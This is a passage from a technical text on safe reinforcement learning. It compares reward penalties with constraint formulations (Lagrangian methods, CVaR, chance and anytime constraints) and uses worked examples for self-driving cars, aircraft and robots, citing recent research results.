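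$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the per-step penalty $C$ must exceed 0.106. A penalty of 0.106 at every step forever has a discounted sum of $0.106/(1-0.99)$, or about 10.6. If the program ends the episode at the violation, the designer has to subtract that whole sum at once. Subtracting only 0.106 would make the penalty a hundred times too small.

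The agent can collect at most 9.56 points in the ten steps before the violation. The lump-sum penalty of 10.57, discounted over ten steps, subtracts the same 9.56. Any larger penalty leaves the unsafe agent with a negative total, so it does worse than a safe agent, whose total is never negative.

| Rewards per step | $\gamma$ | $H$ | $C$ must exceed | As a lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
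| 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 21 | 0.235 | 23.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 210 | 7.25 | 725 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 30 | 22.6 | 226 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.99 | 10 | 1.106 | 110.6 |

A car needs about 2.1 seconds to stop from 30 mph, which is 21 steps at ten decisions per second and 210 steps at a hundred. A team that shortens the time step without changing anything else therefore needs a penalty thirty times as large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty 30 steps in the future is discounted to only 4% of its value, so it has to be correspondingly larger.

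In the last row, the rewards span the same range but are never positive. The agent may then lose up to 100 points in total by driving safely, and it can avoid losing them by crashing early. The car in the first section is an example, since it loses a point per second and does best by crashing.

### Whether the penalty distorts the task

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that a large penalty can keep the agent safe without spoiling its driving. A *value function* gives the highest return the agent can reach from each state. The paper calls it *safe* if every policy that achieves it avoids violations wherever possible and also earns the highest return of all policies that do so. It proves that some finite penalty always produces a safe value function, and that every larger penalty does too. A policy that never commits a violation never incurs the penalty, so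 raising the penalty lowers only the returns of unsafe policies.

The proof assumes that outcomes are deterministic, rewards are bounded, the agent starts where it can still avoid a violation, and every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within a bounded time. It applies only to exactly optimal policies.

The required penalty depends on the rest of the reward, as Massiani and colleagues showed with a simulated satellite. The satellite should hold a certain distance from a planet, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they gave a reward of 1 for resting at the target and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave the reward for being near the target at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect points while flying past the target towards an unavoidable failure. When they instead subtracted points for high speed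 and for thrust, the penalty had to be 136. A designer who changes any part of the reward therefore has to recalculate the penalty, even if the harm of a crash stays the same, as it did in all three cases.

The required penalty grows exponentially with the time between the irrecoverable state and the violation, so they advise penalising the earliest event in the chain. For example, a penalty for failing to brake when the gap becomes too short can be much smaller than one for the collision that follows.

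### Random outcomes and imperfect training

On a real road, the same action can have different results. A pedestrian may or may not step out, so even the most careful policy has some chance of a collision and will sometimes incur the penalty. The arguments above rely on safe policies never incurring it.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes. They call an action safe if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of a violation below $p$. For every other action, they assume that a violation follows within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the main condition on the penalty becomes

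$$C > \frac{1-q\gamma^H}{q\gamma^H-p}$$

If $p$ is 0.01, $q$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $H$ is 10, then $C$ must exceed 1.24, which is a lump sum of 124, compared with 10.6 in the deterministic case. The formula works only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$. Thomas and colleagues remark that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, in which case the condition never holds. It can hold if there is a clear gap in risk, with every action either nearly harmless or very dangerous. Driving rarely has such a gap, since a car can follow another at 40 m, 35 m, 30 m or any distance in between.

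When every route carries some risk of collision, a penalty makes the agent trade that risk against reward. Suppose a fast route earns 100 points and leads to a collision on one trip in 10,000, and a slow route earns 90 points and leads to a collision on one trip in 100,000. The slow route scores higher on average only if the penalty exceeds about 111,000 points. With a penalty of ten million, the slow route averages −10 points, so staying parked, which scores zero, is better than either. Designers can set a penalty that produces the risk they want only if they know the collision rates of the available policies in advance. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to carry over to random disturbances if the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance. Where it cannot, they recommend a limit on risk and expect a penalty to make the policy worse.

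In theory, no penalty is too large, but large penalties can cause problems when training is imperfect. A neural network estimates the values of similar states together, so a huge penalty beyond a cliff edge also lowers the estimates for safe states near the edge. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in this case. In the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, a larger $C$ led to fewer violations but slower learning. In practice, designers therefore want the smallest penalty that works.

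Their algorithm, which recalculates $C$ from the rewards observed so far, earned at least as much reward on four simulated robots as several constraint-based methods, with a fraction of the violations. However, it also trained on a learned model's predictions up to ten steps ahead, and the constraint-based methods had no such model. Removing the penalty increased violations, so the penalty helped, but the comparison with constraint-based methods does not show that penalties are better than constraints.

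### How the Lagrangian method enforces a constraint

The *Lagrangian method* adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ during training by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and calculate the average cost, $J_c$.
2. Train the policy on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$.
3. Update the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

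Suppose the threshold $d$ is 0.01 red lights per trip, the multiplier is 20 and the step size is 100. In a batch of 1,000 trips the car runs 50 lights, so $J_c$ is 0.05. The new multiplier is $20 + 100 \times (0.05 - 0.01) = 24$, and each red light the car runs now subtracts 24 points from the agent's reward. If the car runs only 4 lights in the next 1,000 trips, the multiplier falls to $24 + 100 \times (0.004 - 0.01) = 23.4$. A problem with several limits has a multiplier for each.

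The multiplier changes only after the rate of violations has changed, so it always lags behind the car's behavior. It keeps rising while the car runs too many red lights. By the time the car complies, the multiplier is often higher than necessary, and the car hesitates even at green lights. The multiplier then falls slowly until running a red light again earns more reward than the penalty takes away, and the cycle repeats. The method also needs violations to raise the multiplier from a low starting point, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a car on a public road.

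In some problems the oscillation never stops. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, simulated an agent with one state and two actions that had to choose the less rewarding action at least half the time. When he updated the multiplier more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between always choosing that action and never choosing it. When he updated the multiplier faster than the policy, the policy slowly settled on choosing it half the time. He notes that nearly all published methods of this type update the multiplier more slowly.

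### When the right weight is not enough

Designers cannot always run the Lagrangian method once and then reuse the final multiplier as an ordinary penalty. Szepesvári gives a two-state example in which this fails. The agent starts on the left or on the right and takes one action. It receives a reward and a second score, and the average of the second score must not fall below zero.

| Start | Action | Reward | Second score |
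|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left | Move right | 1 | −1 |
| Right | Stay (the only option) | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, and let $p$ be the probability that it then stays there. The averages are

$$\text{reward} = 0.8(1-p) + 0.2, \qquad \text{second score} = -0.8(1-p) + 0.2$$

The second score is at least zero if $p$ is at least 0.75. The reward falls as $p$ rises, so the best policy that meets the constraint stays with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4. Only two policies are deterministic. Always moving right earns 1 but has a second score of −0.6, which breaks the constraint. Always staying meets the constraint but earns only 0.2.

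A fixed weight $\lambda$ on the second score could replace the constraint. On the left, staying is then worth 0 and moving is worth $1 - \lambda$. If the weight is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the constraint. If it is above 1, the agent always stays and earns 0.2. At exactly 1, the correct multiplier, the two actions are worth the same, so every value of $p$ has a combined score of 0.4. This includes both the best policy, $p = 0.75$, and the policy that always moves, so the correct weight does not lead a learning algorithm to choose 0.75 over any other value.

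The best $p$ also depends on where the agent starts. If it starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best $p$ is one third, but the same policy breaks the constraint when that probability rises to 0.8. Similarly, a car that meets a limit on its average cost in one city may break it in another with more difficult junctions.

Szepesvári himself doubts that people would accept a car that acts at random. If a car decides at random whether to overtake, it is hard to explain the decision afterwards or to hold anyone responsible. Recording the random numbers makes a trip reproducible but doesn't solve either problem. Designers could restrict the search to deterministic policies, but Szepesvári cites a proof by Eugene Feinberg that even checking whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Little randomness is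 needed, however, because with $n$ constraints there is always a best policy that randomises in at most $n$ states.

The difficulty disappears when the threshold is zero. Massiani and colleagues point out that the problem then reduces to an ordinary one in which the agent may use only actions that keep it out of irrecoverable states, and an ordinary problem always has a deterministic best policy. The case for a constraint over a penalty is therefore strongest when the limit allows some violations.

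In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues propose to keep updating the multipliers after training. Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. A deterministic policy that looks only at the agent's position always goes from the base to the same region, so it never visits the other. No fixed weights make the agent learn a policy that reliably does better. They therefore train a policy that observes the current multipliers as well as the position. During operation, the multiplier of a neglected region rises until the agent goes there. They prove that the agent then meets every requirement in the long run and that its average reward is within a fixed margin of the best possible. A smaller step size reduces this margin.

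The agent's choices then follow from its record, which makes them easier to explain than random choices. This seems an excellent solution for a patrol drone, but it has an odd consequence for a car at red lights. The multiplier falls while the car behaves well, until the benefit of running a light outweighs the penalty again.

### What a single reward cannot express

These examples bear on the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's proposal that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If he is right, a separate constraint is convenient but in principle unnecessary.

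Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a single reward cannot reproduce a constraint if it must rank all policies in the right order, unless the constraint is trivial, for instance because every policy meets it. Such a reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. If the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists, but the designers would have to know the policy already, and training rarely finds the exact optimum. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training produces.

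Three policies for the car illustrate the problem. The threshold is 10 red lights per 1,000 trips.

| Policy | Return per trip | Red lights per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Timid | 80 | 0 |
| Normal | 90 | 5 |
| Reckless | 120 | 12 |

Under the constraint, the normal policy is the best of the three, because the reckless one is over the threshold and the timid one earns less. No penalty makes the normal policy score highest, because it beats the timid one only if the penalty for running a red light is less than 2,000 points, and beats the reckless one only if the penalty is more than about 4,290.

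*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the five conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. Four are the classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when the agent puts an extra step before each outcome. Constraints can violate the axiom of *independence*, which requires that if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed in equal parts with the same third option.

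In their example, the constraint requires a second score of at least 0. Option A has an average reward of 0.5 and a second score of 0. Option B has a reward of 1 but a second score of −1, which violates the constraint, so A is better. Option C has a reward of 0 and a second score of 1. The preference reverses when A and B are each mixed equally with C, because both mixtures meet the constraint and the one with B earns 0.5, while the one with A earns 0.25.

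A limit on average cost allows a dangerous trip if enough harmless trips offset it. That is reasonable for a fleet's fuel consumption but much harder to defend for running red lights outside a school, where designers may be better off with a threshold of zero or a limit on each trip.

### Tuning penalties as requirements multiply

Even where suitable penalties exist, finding them takes many training runs. Roy, Girgis and colleagues measured how many in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent had to reach a goal in a simple video-game arena while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalties, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination.

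| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well on the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well |

Penalties had no effect when they were too low and distracted the agent from its goal when they were too high. The grid was coarse, so a finer search might have found a good combination of three penalties. But each extra requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven, and changing the main reward means starting the search again.

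They then replaced the penalties with constraints, an approach they call *direct behaviour specification*. Each cost is 1 when the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour. The designer can therefore set a threshold such as "in lava at most 1% of the time" directly. When trained with any one of five constraints, the agent learned the task and kept to the limit.

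With all five constraints at once, the agent settled on a trivial behaviour that kept to the limits, and it never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a constraint that the agent must reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. The multiplier on this constraint grew while the agent fell short of that rate, and the agent learned both to reach the goal and to keep to the limits. Learning was much faster when this multiplier also increased the weight of the main reward, which includes small rewards for getting closer to the goal.

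The success constraint required about 10 million training steps. Each of the 343 penalty runs took 3 million, so together they took about a billion. The longer training may partly explain why the constraints worked, but a designer with a fixed computing budget would still choose them.

A constraint that the agent cannot meet can cause a different failure, in which the multiplier grows without end and training collapses. This happened when Roy and colleagues required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and training did not recover when they replaced the constraint with a feasible one. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that the multipliers and the weight of the main reward add up to 1. A multiplier that keeps rising is therefore a sign that a limit may be impossible to meet or that two limits conflict.

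### Faster correction in 2026

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, address the lag of the multiplier. While the policy is over the threshold, their algorithm adds a temporary amount to it:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla J_c$ measures how sensitive the cost is to small changes in the network's parameters, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess the algorithm tries to remove at once. The policy needs a smaller correction when the cost is more sensitive, because a large one would overshoot. The extra term is zero whenever the policy meets the constraint, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

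They compared twelve algorithms on nine simulated tasks, five with walking or swimming robots and four with navigation around hazards. The threshold was an average cost of 25 per episode. For four of the algorithms, the table shows the number of tasks in which the average cost at the end of training was within the threshold.

| Algorithm | Type | Tasks within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CSPO | Multiplier with extra correction | 9 of 9 |
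| PPO-Lag | Standard Lagrangian method | 5 of 9 |
| EPO | Penalty that a second network adjusts | 8 of 9 |
| IPO | Penalty that grows steeply near the threshold | 1 of 9 |

The standard method exceeded the threshold by less than 2 in three of its four failures and by 5.5 in the other. EPO complied by learning cautious policies. Its average cost was often only about half the threshold, and it earned less reward than CSPO in eight of the nine tasks. CSPO earned more than any other compliant algorithm in all four navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, however, it earned about 2,000 points, while three other algorithms stayed within the threshold and earned more than 2,700.

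These results favour constraints, with some reservations. Both penalty methods in the table adjust to the threshold during training, so the comparison doesn't test a fixed penalty like the one Thomas and colleagues calculate. CSPO also needs its own tuning. Belouadah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for the walking and swimming robots and 0.3 for navigation, although they also propose a rule that sets it automatically. CSPO still violates the constraint during training, and their count of violations leaves out the first 30%, when an untrained policy is likely to do the most harm.

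### A rule for choosing

Designers can start by asking whether a useful policy could avoid the violation altogether. If so, the limit suits a hard constraint, and in theory a constraint threshold of zero and a sufficiently large penalty lead to the same policy. The penalty is simpler when there is only one such limit and the time from irrecoverable state to violation is short. The aircraft's minimum altitude is a good candidate for a penalty. In the 60-degree dive from the first section, levelling out at 4 g takes about 2.4 seconds, or 24 steps at ten decisions per second. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a lump-sum penalty above about 27 is enough in a deterministic simulator. In gusty air, designers would also need a safety margin above the minimum altitude.

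If every useful policy carries some risk, such as the risk of collision in traffic, a constraint with a threshold above zero is better than a penalty. Designers can take the threshold from a legal or safety target, while the right penalty depends on collision rates they do not yet know. They should then test the final policy against the threshold, because even the correct Lagrange multiplier does not guarantee that the policy meets it.

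Fuel, wear and journey time belong in the reward because a saving in one can make up for an increase in another, and the designers can often express the trade-off in money.

When a task has three or more limits, separate constraints are usually worth the added complexity, even where penalties would work in theory, because they need much less tuning. One of the constraints should require success, such as arriving on at least 99% of trips, so that the agent cannot satisfy the others by doing nothing. Neither penalties nor constraints prevent violations while the agent is still learning, so early training should take place in a simulator. A limit that must hold on every real trip also needs a run-time filter.

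## Choosing the form of a constraint and its threshold

Most of the constraints so far limit the average total cost of an episode, but two policies with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose the cost is 1 for every time step the car spends above the speed limit. Policy A speeds for one step on every trip. Policy B keeps to the limit on 99 trips out of 100 and speeds for 100 steps on the other one. Both have an average cost of 1 per trip, but A breaks the limit on 100% of its trips and B on 1%.

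Other forms of constraint distinguish the two policies. In the table, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $C$ is the total cost of a trip, and the last two columns show the value each policy reaches.

| What the constraint limits | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of any violation | $P(c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$ | 100% | 1% |
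| Average cost of the worst 10% of trips | $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le d$ | 1 | 10 |
| Total cost of every trip | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | 1 | 100 |
| Cost at every step | $P(c_t \le d_t) = 1$ for all $t$ | 1 | 1 |

If designers allow violations on 5% of trips, B passes and A fails, but the result reverses if they instead allow a total cost of 5 on any one trip. With a threshold of zero, all five forms require that the car never speeds, so the choice between them matters only when the designers tolerate some violations.

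### Bounding the probability of a violation

The survey by Wachi and colleagues works out which forms can stand in for which others. Its most useful result for designers is an inequality:

$$P(\text{any violation}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violating steps}]$$

A trip with a violation has at least one violating step, so the average number of violating steps per trip is at least the share of trips with a violation. Designers who want violations on at most 1% of trips can therefore set a threshold of 0.01 on this average and use any ordinary algorithm for constrained problems.

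The substitute constraint can be much stricter than the original. Policy B already violates on only 1% of trips, but it averages one violating step per trip, which is 100 times the threshold. If its violations still last 100 steps each, they can occur on at most one trip in 10,000.

The two sides are equal if a violation can happen only once per episode. For example, if a collision ends the episode and has a cost of 1, the average undiscounted cost per episode is the probability of a collision. For speeding, designers can get the same effect by assigning a cost only to the first violation on each trip, which requires the agent to observe whether one has already occurred. But the agent then has no incentive to slow down once it is speeding, so designers need to add a second cost for the time it spends above the limit.

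Designers can also limit the probability that a trip's total cost exceeds a budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies this form, known as a *chance constraint*:

$$P\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t \le d\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\gamma = 1$, it can express a rule such as "at most 1% of trips may include more than ten seconds of speeding".

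### The worst share of trips

A limit on the probability of violations does not account for how bad they are. Under the ten-second rule, a trip with eleven seconds of speeding counts the same as one with ten minutes. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore uses the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues developed learning algorithms for both kinds of limit in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015). They consider a probability limit particularly useful when there is a clear failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and CVaR more informative when the size of the loss matters.

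With $\alpha$ as the worst share, the definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C-\nu)\big]\right\}$$

The best value of $\nu$ is a cut-off that at most a share $\alpha$ of trips exceed, and the second term adds the average excess over it, divided by $\alpha$. For policy B and the worst 10% of trips, the cut-off is 0 because 99% of trips have zero cost. The excess averages 1 over all trips, and dividing by 0.1 gives 10. For the worst 1% of trips the result is 100, and for $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average cost.

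Papers differ in their notation. Chow and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so their 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 here. A team that copies the number without converting it could end up applying the limit to the worst 90% of trips instead of the worst 10%.

CVaR adds nothing when the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If collisions happen on a share $p$ of trips, and $p$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the CVaR is $p/\alpha$. CVaR becomes useful when the cost varies in size, as with impact speed or time spent too close to another car.

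Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured tail costs for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a cost threshold of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten costliest. In all nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, this tail cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the threshold. However, in eight of the nine, the average cost per episode also exceeded the threshold. The other combination met the threshold on average, with an average cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139, but it earned only about a ninth of the reward of the best policies on that task.

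On a navigation task with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including direct limits on CVaR, but none solved the problem. As they tightened each one, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. In two other tasks, where simulated legged robots had to keep to a speed limit, several methods brought the worst-tenth cost within the threshold and kept the reward high. One was the ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower threshold on average cost.

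Their explanation is that a policy can control its worst episodes only if episodes that are both safe and successful are common. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes were rare or earned little reward. Before tightening a constraint, designers can check for this problem by measuring how much reward the policy earns in its safe episodes.

### Limits on every trip and at every moment

Some budgets must hold on every trip. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that must not run out of fuel between two cities. The cost is the fuel used, and the budget $B$ is the size of the tank. Their *anytime constraint* requires the running total to stay within the budget throughout the trip:

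$$P\left(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \;\text{ for every } k\right) = 1$$

If costs are never negative, limiting the running total throughout the trip is the same as limiting the total at the end. The two limits differ when the car can refuel, because refuelling counts as a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the car needs 60 litres to reach a station at the end of the route, where it takes on 20. The final total would be 40 litres, which is within the budget, but the car would run out of fuel before it reached the station.

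To use such a budget well, the agent has to observe how much of it remains. Suppose the first half of the route takes 20 or 30 litres, depending on traffic, and the second half takes 30 litres by the fast road or 20 by the slow one. An agent that observes only its position must always choose the slow road, because it may already have used 30 litres, and another 30 would exceed the tank's capacity. An agent that also observes the fuel gauge can take the fast road whenever traffic was light. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best policy needs to observe only the current state and the running total, and that it needs no randomness, unlike the policies for average costs in the previous section.

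Finding the best policy under this kind of constraint is NP-hard, because deciding which costs to accept within a budget is as hard as choosing the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable when costs come in coarse units, such as whole litres.

Observing the remaining budget also turns a limit on a whole trip into a limit on each step. The threshold starts at $b_1 = d$ and shrinks as the agent spends:

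$$c_t \le b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t$$

The survey by Wachi and colleagues uses this conversion, adjusted for discounting, to show that a per-step limit with a changing threshold can express both a fixed per-step limit and a limit on the total cost of every trip. It recommends per-step limits because they are easier to handle, though in 2024 most openly available software supported only limits on total cost.

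A step limit can leave the agent with no permitted action, for instance if every action would use 0.5 units of the budget and only 0.1 remains. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) give the agent an emergency stop that returns it to its starting state, and penalise the action that led to the dead end. Their agents broke no limits in the reported experiments, even during training. The method assumes that such a stop exists, which is reasonable for a laboratory robot with a person standing by but not for an aircraft in a dive.

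Limits that must hold with probability 1 also fail where disturbances have no upper bound. If a strong enough gust can push the aircraft below its minimum altitude no matter how it is flown, no policy meets the constraint. The designers then need either a limit that must hold with some probability below 1 or an explicit bound on the gusts they design for.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* tests an algorithm designed to keep the policy safe at every step. The algorithm estimates the smallest safety margin that the policy will reach from each state and uses this to cap the state's value, so that extra reward cannot make up for a poor margin. In eleven simulated tasks with hostile disturbances, its average cost never exceeded 0.03 per episode. One version of the Lagrangian method averaged at least 0.25 in every task, and another averaged at least 0.12 in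 nine tasks and 0.00 in the other two. All three algorithms had the same target because the threshold was zero, so the differences come from how they learn. The safety proof covers only problems with a finite number of states and does not carry over to the neural networks in these tests.

### How discounting hides late violations

With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ to the discounted cost. At ten decisions per second, step 500 comes 50 seconds into the trip. A car can therefore break the speed limit for that one step on every trip and still meet a threshold of 0.01 on discounted cost.

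Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, show how far a lower threshold can make up for this. A violation at or before step $T$ adds at least $\gamma^T$ to the discounted cost. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \gamma^T \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\text{violation by step } T) \le \delta$$

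where $c_t$ is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. For a 1% limit over the first 100 steps, the threshold is 0.0037. Over 500 steps it is 0.000066. After step $T$ there is no guarantee at all.

Leaving the cost undiscounted is simpler. Chow and colleagues do not discount their probability constraints because in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of the undiscounted cost and uses discounting only in the network that predicts future costs, where discounting helps learning.

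### From an accident rate to a threshold

Safety targets usually come as a rate per kilometre or per hour, whereas a constraint needs a probability per episode. Suppose the target is one collision per million kilometres and each training episode is a 5 km trip. The threshold is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ km}} \times 5 \text{ km} = 0.000005$$

or 5 in a million. For the 10 km trip of the first section it is 10 in a million. A team that lengthens its episodes without changing the threshold makes the target stricter by accident.

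This conversion assumes that the training trips resemble real ones, but designers often make dangerous scenes more common in the simulator. Suppose every episode has a pedestrian stepping into the road, which happens once per 1,000 km in real traffic. A million kilometres of real driving then contain 1,000 such scenes, so a target of one collision per million kilometres gives a threshold of 0.001 collisions per episode. If other kinds of scene also cause collisions, the threshold must be lower, because the target covers all collisions.

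Thresholds as low as 5 collisions per million trips are hard to train on. In a batch of 1,000 trips, a policy with ten times the permitted collision rate has no collisions about 95% of the time, so the Lagrangian method would usually lower the weight on collisions when it should raise it. When one collision does occur, the measured rate is 200 times the threshold. Showing in testing that a finished policy meets the threshold takes far more trips.

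Designers can instead put the constraint on a more frequent event that precedes collisions. The robot-navigation paper assigns a cost when the robot comes within a danger distance of an obstacle and ends the episode at a shorter collision distance. If one in 1,000 of these close approaches leads to a collision, a limit of 5 collisions per million trips becomes a limit of 5 close approaches per 1,000 trips. That ratio depends on the policy, which may learn to approach obstacles less often but get closer to them when it does, so the designers have to measure the ratio again after training.

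### Probability constraints on a humanoid and a drone

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use the probability form of the constraint, requiring the robot to stay in a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. At each update, their algorithm calculates the change to the network that would most improve the reward. If that change meets a safety condition, the algorithm applies it. Otherwise, it searches for the closest change that satisfies the condition.

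They prove a bound on violations during training as well as at the end. Let $v_k$ be the amount by which the probability of a violation exceeds $\delta$ after $k$ updates. With a constant step size $h$ and a setting $a$ that controls how quickly the algorithm corrects violations,

$$v_k \le (1-ah)^k\, v_0 + \big(1-(1-ah)^k\big)\,\bar{c}$$

The constant $\bar{c}$ reflects errors in the estimates and shrinks as the algorithm runs more episodes per update and as its estimates become less biased. The excess never rises above $\bar{c}$ if the first policy is safe, and falls towards $\bar{c}$ if it is unsafe. The bound holds with high probability, provided that at every update some change satisfies the safety condition.

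Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and transferred them without further training to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 m high in a squat. In simulation, it broke these limits much less often than when trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm without constraints, and earned a similar reward for walking. In the squatting task, it was also safer than when trained with the Lagrangian method. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only with a suitable weight, which differed from task to task. The real drone flew to changing targets and avoided obstacles, including some that moved towards it. The paper gives no violation rates for the real robots.

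The guarantee does not cover the experiments, as the paper acknowledges. The algorithm ran fewer episodes per update and took larger steps than the proof assumes, and nobody has a tight estimate of the bias in its calculations. A bound that holds with 99% probability over 4,000 updates, roughly the number in the drone's training, would require about 286,000 full episodes per update to estimate the probability of a violation to within one percentage point. The drone's training used 8,192 fragments of about a quarter of a second each. The bound is also weak at the humanoid's settings, where $ah$ is 0.00001. Over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting task, it guarantees only that an unsafe starting policy loses about 6% of its excess.

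Moreover, the experiments did not use the probability constraint. Training on it tended to stall, perhaps because the signal was too sparse, so Mestres and colleagues replaced it with a limit on discounted total cost. They prove that this stand-in keeps the probability of a violation below $\delta\kappa$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{n\,(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,n-1}}$$

for an episode of $n$ steps. Without discounting, $\kappa$ is 1 and the stand-in guarantees the original limit. But they trained with $\gamma = 0.99$. The humanoid's ten-second episodes have 500 steps, which makes $\kappa$ about 30, and with $\delta = 0.1$ the bound on the probability is 3. The drone's have 1,000 steps, and with $\delta = 0.05$ its bound is about 115. A probability is never above 1, so neither bound guarantees anything. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the drone's bound would be 8.6%. The robots' good behaviour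 is therefore evidence that the algorithm works in practice, but the theorem does not explain it.

### Matching the form to the limit

For the car and the aircraft, the forms could be assigned as follows.

| Limit | Form | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Car: collisions | Probability per trip | Target accident rate times trip length |
| Car: speed limit | Cost at every step | Posted limit, which changes along the route |
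| Car: time too close to the car ahead | Average of the worst 1% of trips | Recordings of careful drivers |
| Car: battery charge | Running total on every trip | Usable capacity |
| Aircraft: altitude, load and stall, with bounded gusts | Cost at every step | Zero, with a margin for gusts |
| Aircraft: the same limits, with unbounded gusts | Probability per manoeuvre | Safety target for the whole flight |
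| Aircraft: distance from other traffic | Probability per flight | Target rate per flight hour |
| Aircraft: metal fatigue | Average total cost | Design life divided by planned flights |

Metal fatigue is one of the few safety risks for which a limit on the average works, because damage adds up over the life of the airframe. A gentle flight makes up for a rough one, as long as no single flight exceeds the load limit. Safe flights do not make up for a collision.

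If a car rarely runs red lights, the average number it runs per trip is almost the same as the probability that it runs at least one, because hardly any trip includes two. Designers can then constrain the average, which is easier to train on.

Collisions also need a limit on average impact energy, with a cost proportional to the square of the impact speed, so that braking still lowers the cost when the car can no longer avoid a collision.

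## Ranking rules that can conflict

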